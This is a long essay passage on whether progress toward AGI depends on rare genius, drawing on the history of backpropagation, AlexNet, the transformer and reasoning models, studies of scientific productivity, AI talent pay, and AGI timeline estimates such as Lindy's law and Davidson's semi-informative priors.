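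The second-largest gain in their table came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model rather than more training data. In 2022, a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of OpenAI's test models and to leaving some parameters out of the count. DeepMind's work took skill and a great deal of computing, but many other teams could have done it with the same budget.

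A few contributions would also account for most of the progress if all researchers were equally able and their results differed only by luck. Suppose 1,000 researchers each try one idea, and each idea has a 1% chance of being worth 200 units and is otherwise worth one. Historians will write about the ten or so people whose ideas succeed, because those ideas will make up about two thirds of the total value.

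Four questions are more useful than the size of the gain for judging whether an advance required genius. Did more than one person or group find the idea? Did people already know its parts? How long would someone else have taken to find it? How fast did others copy it?

### Backpropagation

Nearly all neural networks adjust their weights using backpropagation. It works backwards from an error through the layers and calculates how much each weight contributed. Most people associate it with a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

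Several people had found backpropagation before Rumelhart's group did. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general calculation in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki and used it to study rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985. The main ingredient, the chain rule of calculus, dates from the seventeenth century. Without Rumelhart's group, the field would have lost very little time, since two other versions were already in print.

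Linnainmaa, Werbos and LeCun were all students when they did this work. They were very able, and LeCun later became one of the most famous people in AI, but it's hard to believe that only a handful of living people could have done what a master's student did while pursuing another goal. The sixteen years between Linnainmaa's thesis and the 1986 paper probably reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of ability. Few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s, and nobody had a computer fast enough to make the method look impressive.

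The idea spread quickly after 1986, and by 1989 LeCun and colleagues were using it to read handwritten digits. Ho and colleagues report that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022. He kept it the same size but trained it with modern techniques, and it made 60% fewer errors. That improvement is real but small for 33 years of research, because most of the ideas from those years needed bigger networks to have their full effect.

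### The 2012 image-recognition result

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. AlexNet got 15.3% of the test images wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An answer was wrong if none of the program's five best guesses was right.

Nearly every part of AlexNet already existed. Its design was similar to that of LeCun's digit reader, but larger. Other researchers had already run neural networks on graphics cards, the chips that draw images in video games, and the Toronto team trained AlexNet on just two of them in about six days. The contest's photographs came from a project led by Fei-Fei Li, which paid tens of thousands of people over the internet to help label them. AlexNet could not have been trained without this ordinary labour.

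Another group was close behind the Toronto team, or arguably ahead of it. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland ran similar networks on graphics cards to win a contest in recognising traffic signs, and their program made fewer errors than people did. They hadn't entered ImageNet, and if the Toronto team had stayed out as well, somebody would probably have won with a network of this kind within a year or two. By 2013 most of the leading entries used one.

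Other researchers could easily copy AlexNet because the Toronto team published its method. Improvements also came quickly. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, according to a study that Ho and colleagues cite.

Krizhevsky was unusually good at programming graphics cards, and Sutskever was unusually confident that a bigger network would work. Both qualities probably led to AlexNet sooner. They seem to be about as rare as good engineering and stubbornness are in general, so thousands of people have them.

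### The transformer

Eight researchers at Google who were trying to build a better translation system published the transformer in June 2017. The best systems of the time used LSTMs, which read words in order and so can't make good use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at the same time.

Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. He has not yet published the argument, but Patel (2026) reports it in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Many researchers had already seen attention as a way to make training more parallel and to carry information across long passages. Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern in Montreal, had added attention to a translation network in 2014 with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. The main step taken by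 the Google team that invented the transformer was to remove the LSTM and keep the attention.

The dates only partly support Douglas's claim. Two of the parts that make deep transformers trainable weren't available in June 2015. Researchers at Microsoft published residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, in December 2015. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking too much, appeared in 2016. Somebody working in 2015 would have needed substitutes for both. Some existed, so a claim of two years isn't absurd, but a claim of one year is easier to defend.

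Other groups were also getting close to the transformer. In 2016 another Google team built a small network that compared sentences using attention and no LSTM. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, Facebook released a translation system that also replaced the LSTM, though with a different mechanism. It seems likely that another group would have tried attention by itself within a year or two.

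Douglas's argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If the parts were available for two years while many well-equipped people worked on translation, it may have been hard to see how they fitted together. Suppose 500 researchers were in a position to find the transformer and it took them two years. If they were all equally likely to find it, each had about a one in 1,000 chance per year, and a field of 5,000 such people would find an idea of this difficulty about every ten weeks. But we would expect the same delay if five of the 500 had a 10% chance each year and the other 495 had none. One discovery isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but the near misses make the second less likely because they came from several different groups.

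In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, proposes a tutorial that would rebuild the transformer from the simplest language models, one logical step at a time. He complains that existing tutorials make the design seem to have "dropped out of the sky". Such a tutorial would be useful, but it would suffer from hindsight, because its author would know which steps to leave out, while a researcher in 2016 had to choose among dozens of plausible designs.

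The reaction at the time shows how hard that choice was. *Who remembers capsule networks*, from Air Street Press, describes an early discussion of the transformer on the forum Hacker News. Some readers thought the paper would be out of date within months. One asked what it could do for capsule networks, a rival idea that was fashionable in 2017 but that few people use now. Even so, OpenAI released the first GPT, a transformer, within a year, and Google's BERT followed a few months later. The inventors had published everything, so this fast adoption is only weak evidence that the idea was easy to find.

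### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, but it kept the details secret. This secrecy makes o1 a much better test than the transformer of whether only exceptional people can reproduce an advance.

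DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released the full model, R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics, along with a paper explaining how it worked. The core method was simple. The team gave a language model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct ones, and the model learned without being told that longer reasoning helped. An experimental version rose from about 16% to 71% on a difficult American mathematics contest with this training alone. Moonshot AI released a comparable model on the same day as R1.

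Researchers already knew the techniques involved. Step-by-step prompting was several years old, reinforcement learning was decades old, and a Stanford group had trained a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022. DeepSeek had published a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. The company was therefore already working in this direction and might have reached a similar result without OpenAI's example.

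In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said there were no mysterious geniuses behind an earlier model. He said the team was mostly recent graduates of top Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution later found that more than half of the roughly 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. So the company can't have depended mainly on hiring people who had learned how to build such models in California.

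Graduates of China's best universities are above average, but those universities produce thousands of them every year. Liang also had an incentive to boast about how well his company trained young people. Still, if a team like this could reproduce o1 within months, doing so required ability far below genius.

But knowing that something works is a large advantage. OpenAI had to decide that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth a big investment, while its rivals could see that it worked. According to news reports, OpenAI had an early version of the method in November 2023, so its real lead was probably over a year. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, which would have saved DeepSeek some of the work. These points weaken the case that ordinary research effort is enough, but the release of o1 did not reveal how to build it,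 and at least two Chinese companies worked that out.

The transformer and reasoning models both proved useful for much more than their inventors' immediate goals. Patel notes that researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, just as the transformer began with translation. Researchers with modest aims can therefore make advances with enormous effects.

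### Merton and the genius who makes many discoveries

Like backpropagation, many scientific discoveries have been made independently by more than one person. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. Often a second person was close to the same result but stopped after hearing that someone else had published it. Merton noted that many people had independently proposed this theory before him.

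Merton thought a genius might be someone who makes many discoveries, each of which other people would have made later. His example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton and Elinor Barber went through about 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin acknowledged others had made independently. Thirty other scientists had made those 32 discoveries between them. Some were great physicists such as Hermann von Helmholtz, but others were much less distinguished. Kelvin therefore did the work of many scientists, although others could have reached each of these results without him.

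Noam Shazeer may be a case of this kind in AI. Huxiu's *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), an article about his move from Google to OpenAI, credits him with important parts of the transformer's attention mechanism. It also credits him with mixture of experts, in which each input uses only part of a large network, and multi-query attention, which makes models cheaper to run. Other researchers had worked on mixtures of experts since 1991, and the transformer paper had seven other authors. Still, it is remarkable that one researcher is credited with so many ideas that companies use today.

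Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, is another candidate. Tadepalli uses him to criticise economic models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which is surely implausible, as Tadepalli says. But first-year students haven't been trained, so comparing Radford with other professionals would be more informative. In 2018, the year of the first GPT, at least three other groups published closely related ways of training a network on plain text before teaching it particular tasks.

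A genius of Merton's kind can still make a big difference to when discoveries happen. Suppose one person makes ten discoveries, each of which would have taken somebody else a year longer. Losing that person delays the field by about a year if the discoveries are independent, but by ten years if each depends on the one before.

Merton's argument has a weakness, because historians can make two discoveries look the same by describing them loosely. Linnainmaa had the calculation behind backpropagation but wasn't trying to train a neural network, and someone still had to see the connection. The more precisely one describes an idea, the fewer people turn out to have had it. For AI, the loose description is often good enough, because a company needs a method that works, whether or not it is identical to a rival's.

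### Ideas that nobody found

All of this evidence comes from ideas that somebody found, because undiscovered ideas leave no record. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and grab one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, about 368 apples have one hand on them, 264 have two or more, and 368 have none. About 42% of the picked apples are therefore multiple discoveries, even though more than a third of all the apples are still on the tree. Frequent multiple discovery therefore doesn't show that every worthwhile idea soon attracts several discoverers.

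The histories of backpropagation and the transformer cover only problems that people managed to solve. The record of solved problems would be the same however many others were too hard for anyone to solve, so it can't show whether AGI requires solving one of those.

Multiple discovery is probably more common than the record shows, because the scooped researchers Merton described never published and companies now keep many of their methods secret. Other good ideas came too early to work. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Branwen describes rereading papers that were "onto the right things", such as training a single model on several kinds of data, but lacked the necessary data and compute. Later readers forgot these papers, which makes the eventual inventors look more original than they were.

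Researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements first. Tadepalli gives two examples that can't be repeated: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Tyler's worry that the remaining problems are harder is therefore reasonable, though the record doesn't show how much harder they are.

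## How much more the best researchers contribute

If the remaining problems are harder than the ones people have solved, a company can hire more researchers or look for better ones. The choice depends on how much researchers differ, and on whether several ordinary researchers can do the work of an exceptional one. Most of the evidence comes from sciences other than AI.

### Why output is so uneven

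In the 1920s the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted scientists' publications and found that the number of authors who publish *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 people who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. If nobody published more than ten, the most prolific 8% of authors would write about 30% of the papers.

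Recent figures are more extreme. The blog Nintil cites a 2014 study in which John Ioannidis and colleagues looked at the 15 million scientists who published anything between 1996 and 2011. The 1% who published every year accounted for about 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations. Some of this reflects rank more than ability, because the head of a large laboratory often appears as an author on everything it produces.

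In 1957 William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered an explanation for why a few researchers produce a great deal and most produce little. He had counted papers and patents at Los Alamos, Brookhaven and other laboratories, and found that output followed a log-normal distribution, which arises when many separate factors multiply. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, he treated a paper as a series of eight hurdles. A researcher has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist through any revisions the journal requires.

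If an average researcher has an even chance of clearing each of the eight hurdles, one project in 256 becomes a paper. Someone who is only 50% better at each of the eight skills clears each hurdle three quarters of the time and produces a paper from about one project in ten. That is about 26 times as many papers from the same number of projects (1.5<sup>8</sup> ≈ 25.6).

People who are good at everything are rare, but not as rare as geniuses. One reader of the post calculated that if the skills are independent, about four researchers in 1,000 are above average at all eight, or about 400 in a field of 100,000. Clearing at least two of the hurdles takes persistence, so a long list of papers is weak evidence of deep insight.

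Another reader pointed out that collaborators can make up for each other's weaknesses. A researcher who always clears the first four hurdles but clears each of the other four only a quarter of the time finishes one project in 256, the same as the average. A second researcher with the opposite strengths does too. If they work together and each handles the hurdles they are good at, they finish every project. Shockley's model explains how one person can produce as much as 26 others, and also how two people with average records can outdo that person if they can divide the work.

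Adding more ordinary researchers still doesn't help if each of them has zero chance of clearing some hurdle. Publication counts can't show whether such a hurdle exists, because almost every published paper is on a problem its authors could handle.

Luck can also produce very uneven output. If a researcher of average ability wins eight grants in a row and each raises their output by half, they too end up 26 times as productive. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage the Matthew effect. Nintil describes a study of scientists who received a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Papers they had published before the appointment gained only about one extra citation each on average, and the effect faded, so fame seems to add little to citations. Money may matter more. Winners of a Dutch grant for young scientists received about three times as much funding over the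 next eight years as unsuccessful applicants, though the winners already had better records.

### Do great advances rest on ordinary work?

Even if a few people write most of the important papers, they may depend on the many who write the rest. Sociologists call this idea the Ortega hypothesis, after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre".

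Jonathan and Stephen Cole's *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) examined how much physics depends on its elite researchers. The Coles took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work those papers cited. According to Nintil, 60% of the citations went to researchers at nine leading departments, which employed 21% of physicists, and 70% went to the 26% of physicists who had won at least one award. Award winners therefore received six to seven times as many citations per person as the rest. Less successful papers also relied mostly on the elite. The Coles concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries build, and suggested that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer people.

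Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test with nearly 870,000 papers from 2003. They ranked the papers by citation count and compared the reference lists of the top 1% with those of the rest. In all four of the broad fields they studied, the top papers cited other top papers more than lesser papers did, whereas if great work rests on ordinary work, papers at every level should cite middling papers equally often.

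Bornmann and colleagues checked whether authors were just citing whatever was already famous. They looked only at references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how popular they would become, and found almost the same pattern. But the differences were much smaller in the physical sciences than in medicine and biology. Of these fields, the physical sciences are the closest to AI, since they include computer science in this data.

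A citation shows at best that the authors used a paper, not that they needed it. The Coles accepted that other scientists would eventually have made any given discovery, though they thought the physicist Murray Gell-Mann would be much harder to replace than someone he cited once. Eminent scientists may be easier to replace than the Coles supposed. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used large-scale citation data to look for papers that served the same function, and concluded that breakthroughs are usually made more than once. Because they infer from citations that two papers are equivalent, their result has some of the same weaknesses as the Coles'.

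Citations also miss much of the necessary work. Thousands of people labelled the photographs that AlexNet learned from, but a researcher who uses those photographs cites one paper by the project's leaders. Reference lists seldom include technicians, programmers or the people who maintain the computers. Bornmann and colleagues add that even the top papers cite much middling work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it.

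Some authors don't even read what they cite. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced references to Ortega through the debate about the Ortega hypothesis and found the same mistakes, such as wrong page numbers, in one article after another. The writers probably copied the reference without opening the book. If they had read it, they would have found that Ortega didn't hold the view they named after him. He didn't distinguish elite scientists from the rest, and thought specialisation had made all modern scientists mediocre.

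### Progress now takes more people

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same trend everywhere they looked, and Nintil notes that a later study with the same method also found it outside the United States.

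"Productivity" here means percentage growth per researcher, so it can fall while each researcher adds more in absolute terms. The twenty-first doubling of the number of components on a chip adds about a million times as many components as the first. Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on whether each doubling should count as an equal achievement.

As chips became harder to improve, the industry hired more people, and this kept chips improving for decades. If each new generation of chips had needed ability that only a handful of people had, an 18-fold increase in staff would probably not have kept the doublings on schedule. Still, chipmakers knew roughly what they were trying to build, while AGI researchers looking for a missing principle of intelligence may not.

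### Two effects of enlarging a field

As a field grows, more of its researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists often write total output as proportional to *L*<sup>λ</sup>, where *L* is the number of researchers and λ is below 1 if there is duplication. With λ = 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to double its output.

In Price's example of blindfolded apple pickers, the original 1,000 people pick about 632 different apples, and 2,000 people at the same tree would pick about 865. Doubling the number of pickers yields only 37% more apples, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. Researchers can see what others have already published, so their λ should be higher. AI companies that keep their methods secret probably lower it, because several of them run the same experiments.

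Duplication also changes what the chip figures imply. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers do only about 4.2 times as much useful work. Ideas would then have become about four times as hard to find, and the rest of the increase in staff would have been wasted on duplicated work.

The other effect is that the best researchers in a larger group are usually better. If ability follows a bell curve and people enter the field at random, the best of 1,000 researchers will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million about 4.9. The table shows both effects, with the output of a 1,000-person field set at 1.

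| Researchers | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.75 | Ability of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected number above four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 32 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 178 | 4.9 | 32 |

Suppose one step towards AGI needs a researcher at least four standard deviations above average in ability. A field of 1,000 would probably have nobody who could take it, while a field of a million would have about 32. Progress would stall while the field was small and resume once it was large, and an observer might credit the amount of labour. But growth would also speed up a step that needed a lot of ordinary work. So the fact that AI progressed faster as the field grew doesn't by itself show which view is right.

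People don't enter a field at random. If the most gifted would have become physicists anyway, expanding physics adds mostly weaker people. Price argued in the 1960s that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total. Stephen Cole and Meyer tested this in *Little science, big science revisited* (1985), which followed new assistant professors of physics in American universities from 1963 to 1975, when hiring rose sharply and then fell. The share whose work was cited within three years of their appointment stayed about the same. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute rises in proportion to the number who enter, which contradicted the advice in Cole's own 1972 paper.

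One citation is a low bar, and the study can't show whether the number of great physicists also rose in proportion. But it suggests the universities had not run out of capable applicants. AI may be similar, since high pay and prestige now attract people who would once have gone into physics or finance.

### What AI companies pay for talent

Shockley noticed that laboratories paid their best researchers only 50% to 100% more than the average, even though the best produced ten times as much. He concluded that managers should hire from the extreme top of the range, because those researchers were cheap for what they produced. AI companies have taken this approach much further than he imagined.

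In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that it had made offers that large for only a few senior roles. According to news reports, the 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke turned down $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory.

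The results at Meta were mixed. At least three researchers left the laboratory within about two months, two of them to return to OpenAI. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division but spared the expensive new group. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and put Meta close to the leading companies on many tests, though it trailed them in coding. It was a clear improvement on the disappointing Llama 4 from a year earlier. But Meta had also been spending heavily on computers, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the new researchers.

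Paying a lot for a top researcher doesn't guarantee that they will stay long. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI, largely to bring back Noam Shazeer. By 2026 he had left for OpenAI.

A company that makes such an offer evidently expects a large return, but the researcher doesn't have to be a genius to provide one. An offer of $250 million over four years is about $63 million a year. Meta spent roughly $70 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025, so someone who made that equipment 0.1% more useful would be worth $70 million a year. If the second-best candidate would have made it 0.05% more useful, hiring the better one is worth an extra $35 million a year, although the two are otherwise hard to tell apart. Pay rises with the budget a person influences, even if nobody's ability changes.

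Pay also reflects what people know. A researcher from a rival laboratory may know which of its experiments failed and which settings made a large training run stable. Thousands of people could have learned this if they had worked there, so knowing it isn't evidence of genius. Few people have this experience because only a few companies can afford the largest runs, however many people have the ability to do the work.

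Companies can also misjudge what a researcher is worth. When several bid for someone whose value is uncertain, the winner tends to be the one that overestimated it most. If Yudkowsky was right that people have trouble distinguishing levels of ability far above their own, executives will often make this mistake. Even an accurate price would only reflect how much a researcher's contribution is worth to one company in a race with others. Finishing six months sooner might be worth an enormous salary to that company.

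### Research taste and the supply of computers

AI researchers are most likely to differ greatly in research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. An idea that works in a small network often fails in a large one, and some ideas help only in large networks. A good idea may also conflict with other methods in a company's training system, so whoever chooses needs to understand how the parts fit together. A bad choice can waste millions of dollars on a single experiment.

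The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a top researcher at a leading AI company gets roughly three to four times as much from the same experiments as a median one. The estimate is mostly based on judgement, because nobody has published a comparison of two such groups using the same computers. The gap is far smaller than Shockley's factor of 26, perhaps because the estimate covers only one skill and because even the median researcher at such a company was hired through a demanding selection process.

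Some people in the industry think taste matters less than this. They say plenty of researchers have enough of it, and that fast, careful engineering is at least as important. Companies compete hard for good engineers, which fits this view. The opposing argument is that companies with this much money would already have hired every engineer they could use, so something other than engineering must be limiting their progress.

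The most commonly proposed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Sutskever has attributed 95% of progress to "the ability to run big experiments quickly". If he is even roughly right, extra staff spend much of their time waiting for machines, and ability matters more than numbers. Suppose a company can afford 100 large experiments a year, and those chosen by a top researcher yield 3.5 times as much progress as those chosen by a median researcher. The top researcher would produce 350 units of progress and the median one 100. With the same computing power, hiring a thousand more median researchers would help only if together they chose better experiments or found ways to make each one cheaper.

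The company could close the gap with more computers instead. If progress rose in proportion to the number of experiments, the weaker team would need to run 3.5 times as many. It could do so in about nine months if computing for experiments grew fivefold a year, as training compute has. If experiments duplicated one another enough to give a λ of 0.5, the team would need about 12 times as many, which would take about 19 months.

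Research taste may also come partly from access to computing power. Someone who has watched fifty large training runs has seen which promising ideas failed, while an equally able researcher at a university may never have watched a large run. A fair comparison would first give median researchers several years of the same experience as the best. DeepSeek's young team is the closest thing to such a test so far, and its success with reasoning models suggests that practice closes some of the gap.

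## How to estimate the difficulty that remains

Nobody can examine the remaining steps towards AGI in advance, so forecasters estimate their difficulty indirectly. Some count the missing ideas or reason from seventy years of failure to build AGI. Others compare AI with evolution and the brain, ask experts, or extend measured trends. Nearly all of these estimates end in a date. That date depends on the number of ideas needed, the labour each one takes, the number of people able to do the work, and the time until computers are powerful enough. Two people who both predict 2040 can therefore have different views on whether AGI needs a genius.

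### Counting the missing ideas

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of missing ideas by the average time each one takes. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to today's language models: neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024). The landmarks are about 14 years apart on average over the whole list, and about five years apart since 2010. Two missing ideas would therefore take about 28 years at the long-run pace and about nine at the recent one.

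Alexander doesn't use an average. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose someone looks at the field at a random moment between two big ideas. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the last comparable idea is *t* years old, the chance of waiting more than *s* further years is

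*t* / (*t* + *s*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally important idea is 9/(9+9), or 50%, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/(9+3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the idea arrives within three years. Deep learning was sixteen years old in 2026, so if AGI needs an idea as important as that, the median wait is sixteen years and the 25th percentile is about five.

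Alexander addresses people who believe that language models can't become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far away. He calculates that they should still give a 25% chance to someone finding the missing idea within three to five years.

The estimate changes a lot if AGI needs more than one such idea. Lindy's formula also follows from assuming that big ideas arrive at random, at a steady rate that nobody knows, and that every rate was equally likely beforehand. On that assumption, the chance that *k* ideas arrive within *s* years is (*s*/(*t* + *s*))<sup>*k*</sup>. With the transformer's nine years, this gives:

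| Ideas needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Two | 9 years | 22 years | 58 years |
| Six | 35 years | 73 years | 183 years |

The last row applies if each of the six unsolved problems mentioned at the start, such as continual learning and data efficiency, needs an idea as important as the transformer. The median for two ideas rises from 22 years to 28 if the lengths of the two waits are independent.

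Estimating the remaining difficulty therefore mostly means counting the ideas AGI still needs, and nobody has a good way to do that. Issawiki's *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI* suggests looking through the insights in works such as *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* and estimating how many of that kind AGI requires, but it gives no number.

The choice of *t* matters just as much. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more idea on the scale of reasoning models, which were two years old in 2026, gets a median estimate of two years. Lindy's law also can't show that an advance is close. In 2009 the latest landmark on Alexander's list was 42 years old, so the rule put the chance of deep learning arriving within a year at about 2%. The next idea as important as the transformer also may not be the one that AGI needs.

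Alexander considers the objection that researchers have already found the easiest ideas. He replies that fields usually grow as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. He therefore expects a shorter wait than Lindy's law suggests. But growth helps only if the new researchers can find the idea, which is the point in dispute.

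He also thinks companies could put a new paradigm to use quickly. The transformer preceded ChatGPT by five years, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the large data centres now exist. This is plausible if the new method runs well on the chips that companies bought for transformers. If it needs different hardware, some of that delay would return.

This method estimates the number of missing ideas and the calendar time each one takes. It leaves out the labour that follows, which may be small, as in Byrnes's guess of 0 to 30 person-years, or very large. It also doesn't account for how many people could have the idea, so the estimate is nine years whether that number is five or fifty thousand.

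### Learning from seventy years of failure

Another approach is to consider only how long people have failed to build AGI, and not what it might require. By a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out, if something has been tried *n* times and has always failed, and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied this to AGI. He counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as one attempt. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, which gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

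Davidson rejected this result because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those odds are too optimistic for a very ambitious project, and an estimate that starts too high is still too high after 64 failures.

His solution was to choose the starting chance separately. If *f* is the chance of success on the first trial, the chance on the next trial after *n* failures is

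1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is one half. Davidson preferred a value between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He got this range by comparing AGI with other kinds of project. One comparison used 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He called all these comparisons "fairly weak".

With *f* = 1/300, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + 1/*f* + *m* − 1). For sixteen years, this is 16/379, or about 4%. With *f* = 1/100, the sixteen-year chance is about 9%.

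Sixty-four years of failure only reduced the estimated yearly chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries should hardly be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first few decades. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must do so mainly because they expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

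### Counting researchers' work instead of years

A year in which fifty people work on AI is a much smaller attempt than a year in which fifty thousand do. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation using research effort, defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years ever devoted to AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field's total rose from 1,000 researcher-years in its early days to 200,000 by 2020 and will reach 800,000 by 2036. If each 1% increase is a trial, there were about 532 trials up to 2020 and there will be about 139 more by 2036. The chance of success on the first trial must also be converted from years to these smaller trials. In an ordinary field whose total grows 4% a year, each year contains about four trials, so a chance of 1/300 a year becomes roughly 1/1,200 a trial. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 139/(532 + 1,200 + 138), or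 about 7%, compared with 4% when each year is a trial. The estimate is higher because AI research would go through 139 trials in those sixteen years, while the ordinary field would go through about 63.

Davidson's own figures for the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 move in the same way, and rise further if trials are increases in the computing power used to develop AI:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
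|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combined several versions into an overall estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

These estimates leave out most of what people now know about AI. If we update the calendar-year calculation to the end of 2026 by adding six more years without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4% to under 3%. The rapid progress during those years doesn't affect the result, because the calculation only includes whether each year ended in AGI. Davidson acknowledged this weakness and meant his result as a starting point to be revised in light of other evidence.

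One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a plain explanation of the model, objected that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense for AGI, because research isn't a series of separate attempts that could each produce it. Davidson defends the model by arguing that its form matters less than the numbers people put into it. He also tried versions in which several steps had to succeed one after another. These gave much lower chances of AGI early on, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple version's.

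When trials are researcher-years, this calculation comes close to measuring total effort, but it can't detect an ability threshold. Suppose only one researcher in a thousand can make progress, and that share stays constant. The work of those few then grows by the same percentages as everyone's, so the calculation gives the same answer with or without a threshold.

### Evolution as proof that no insight is needed

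Evolution, an unthinking process, produced human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argued that engineers, who can apply understanding to the problem, should therefore be able to produce it too.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that we may be unable to infer anything from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or needs so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone who asks how hard it was lives on a planet where it happened.

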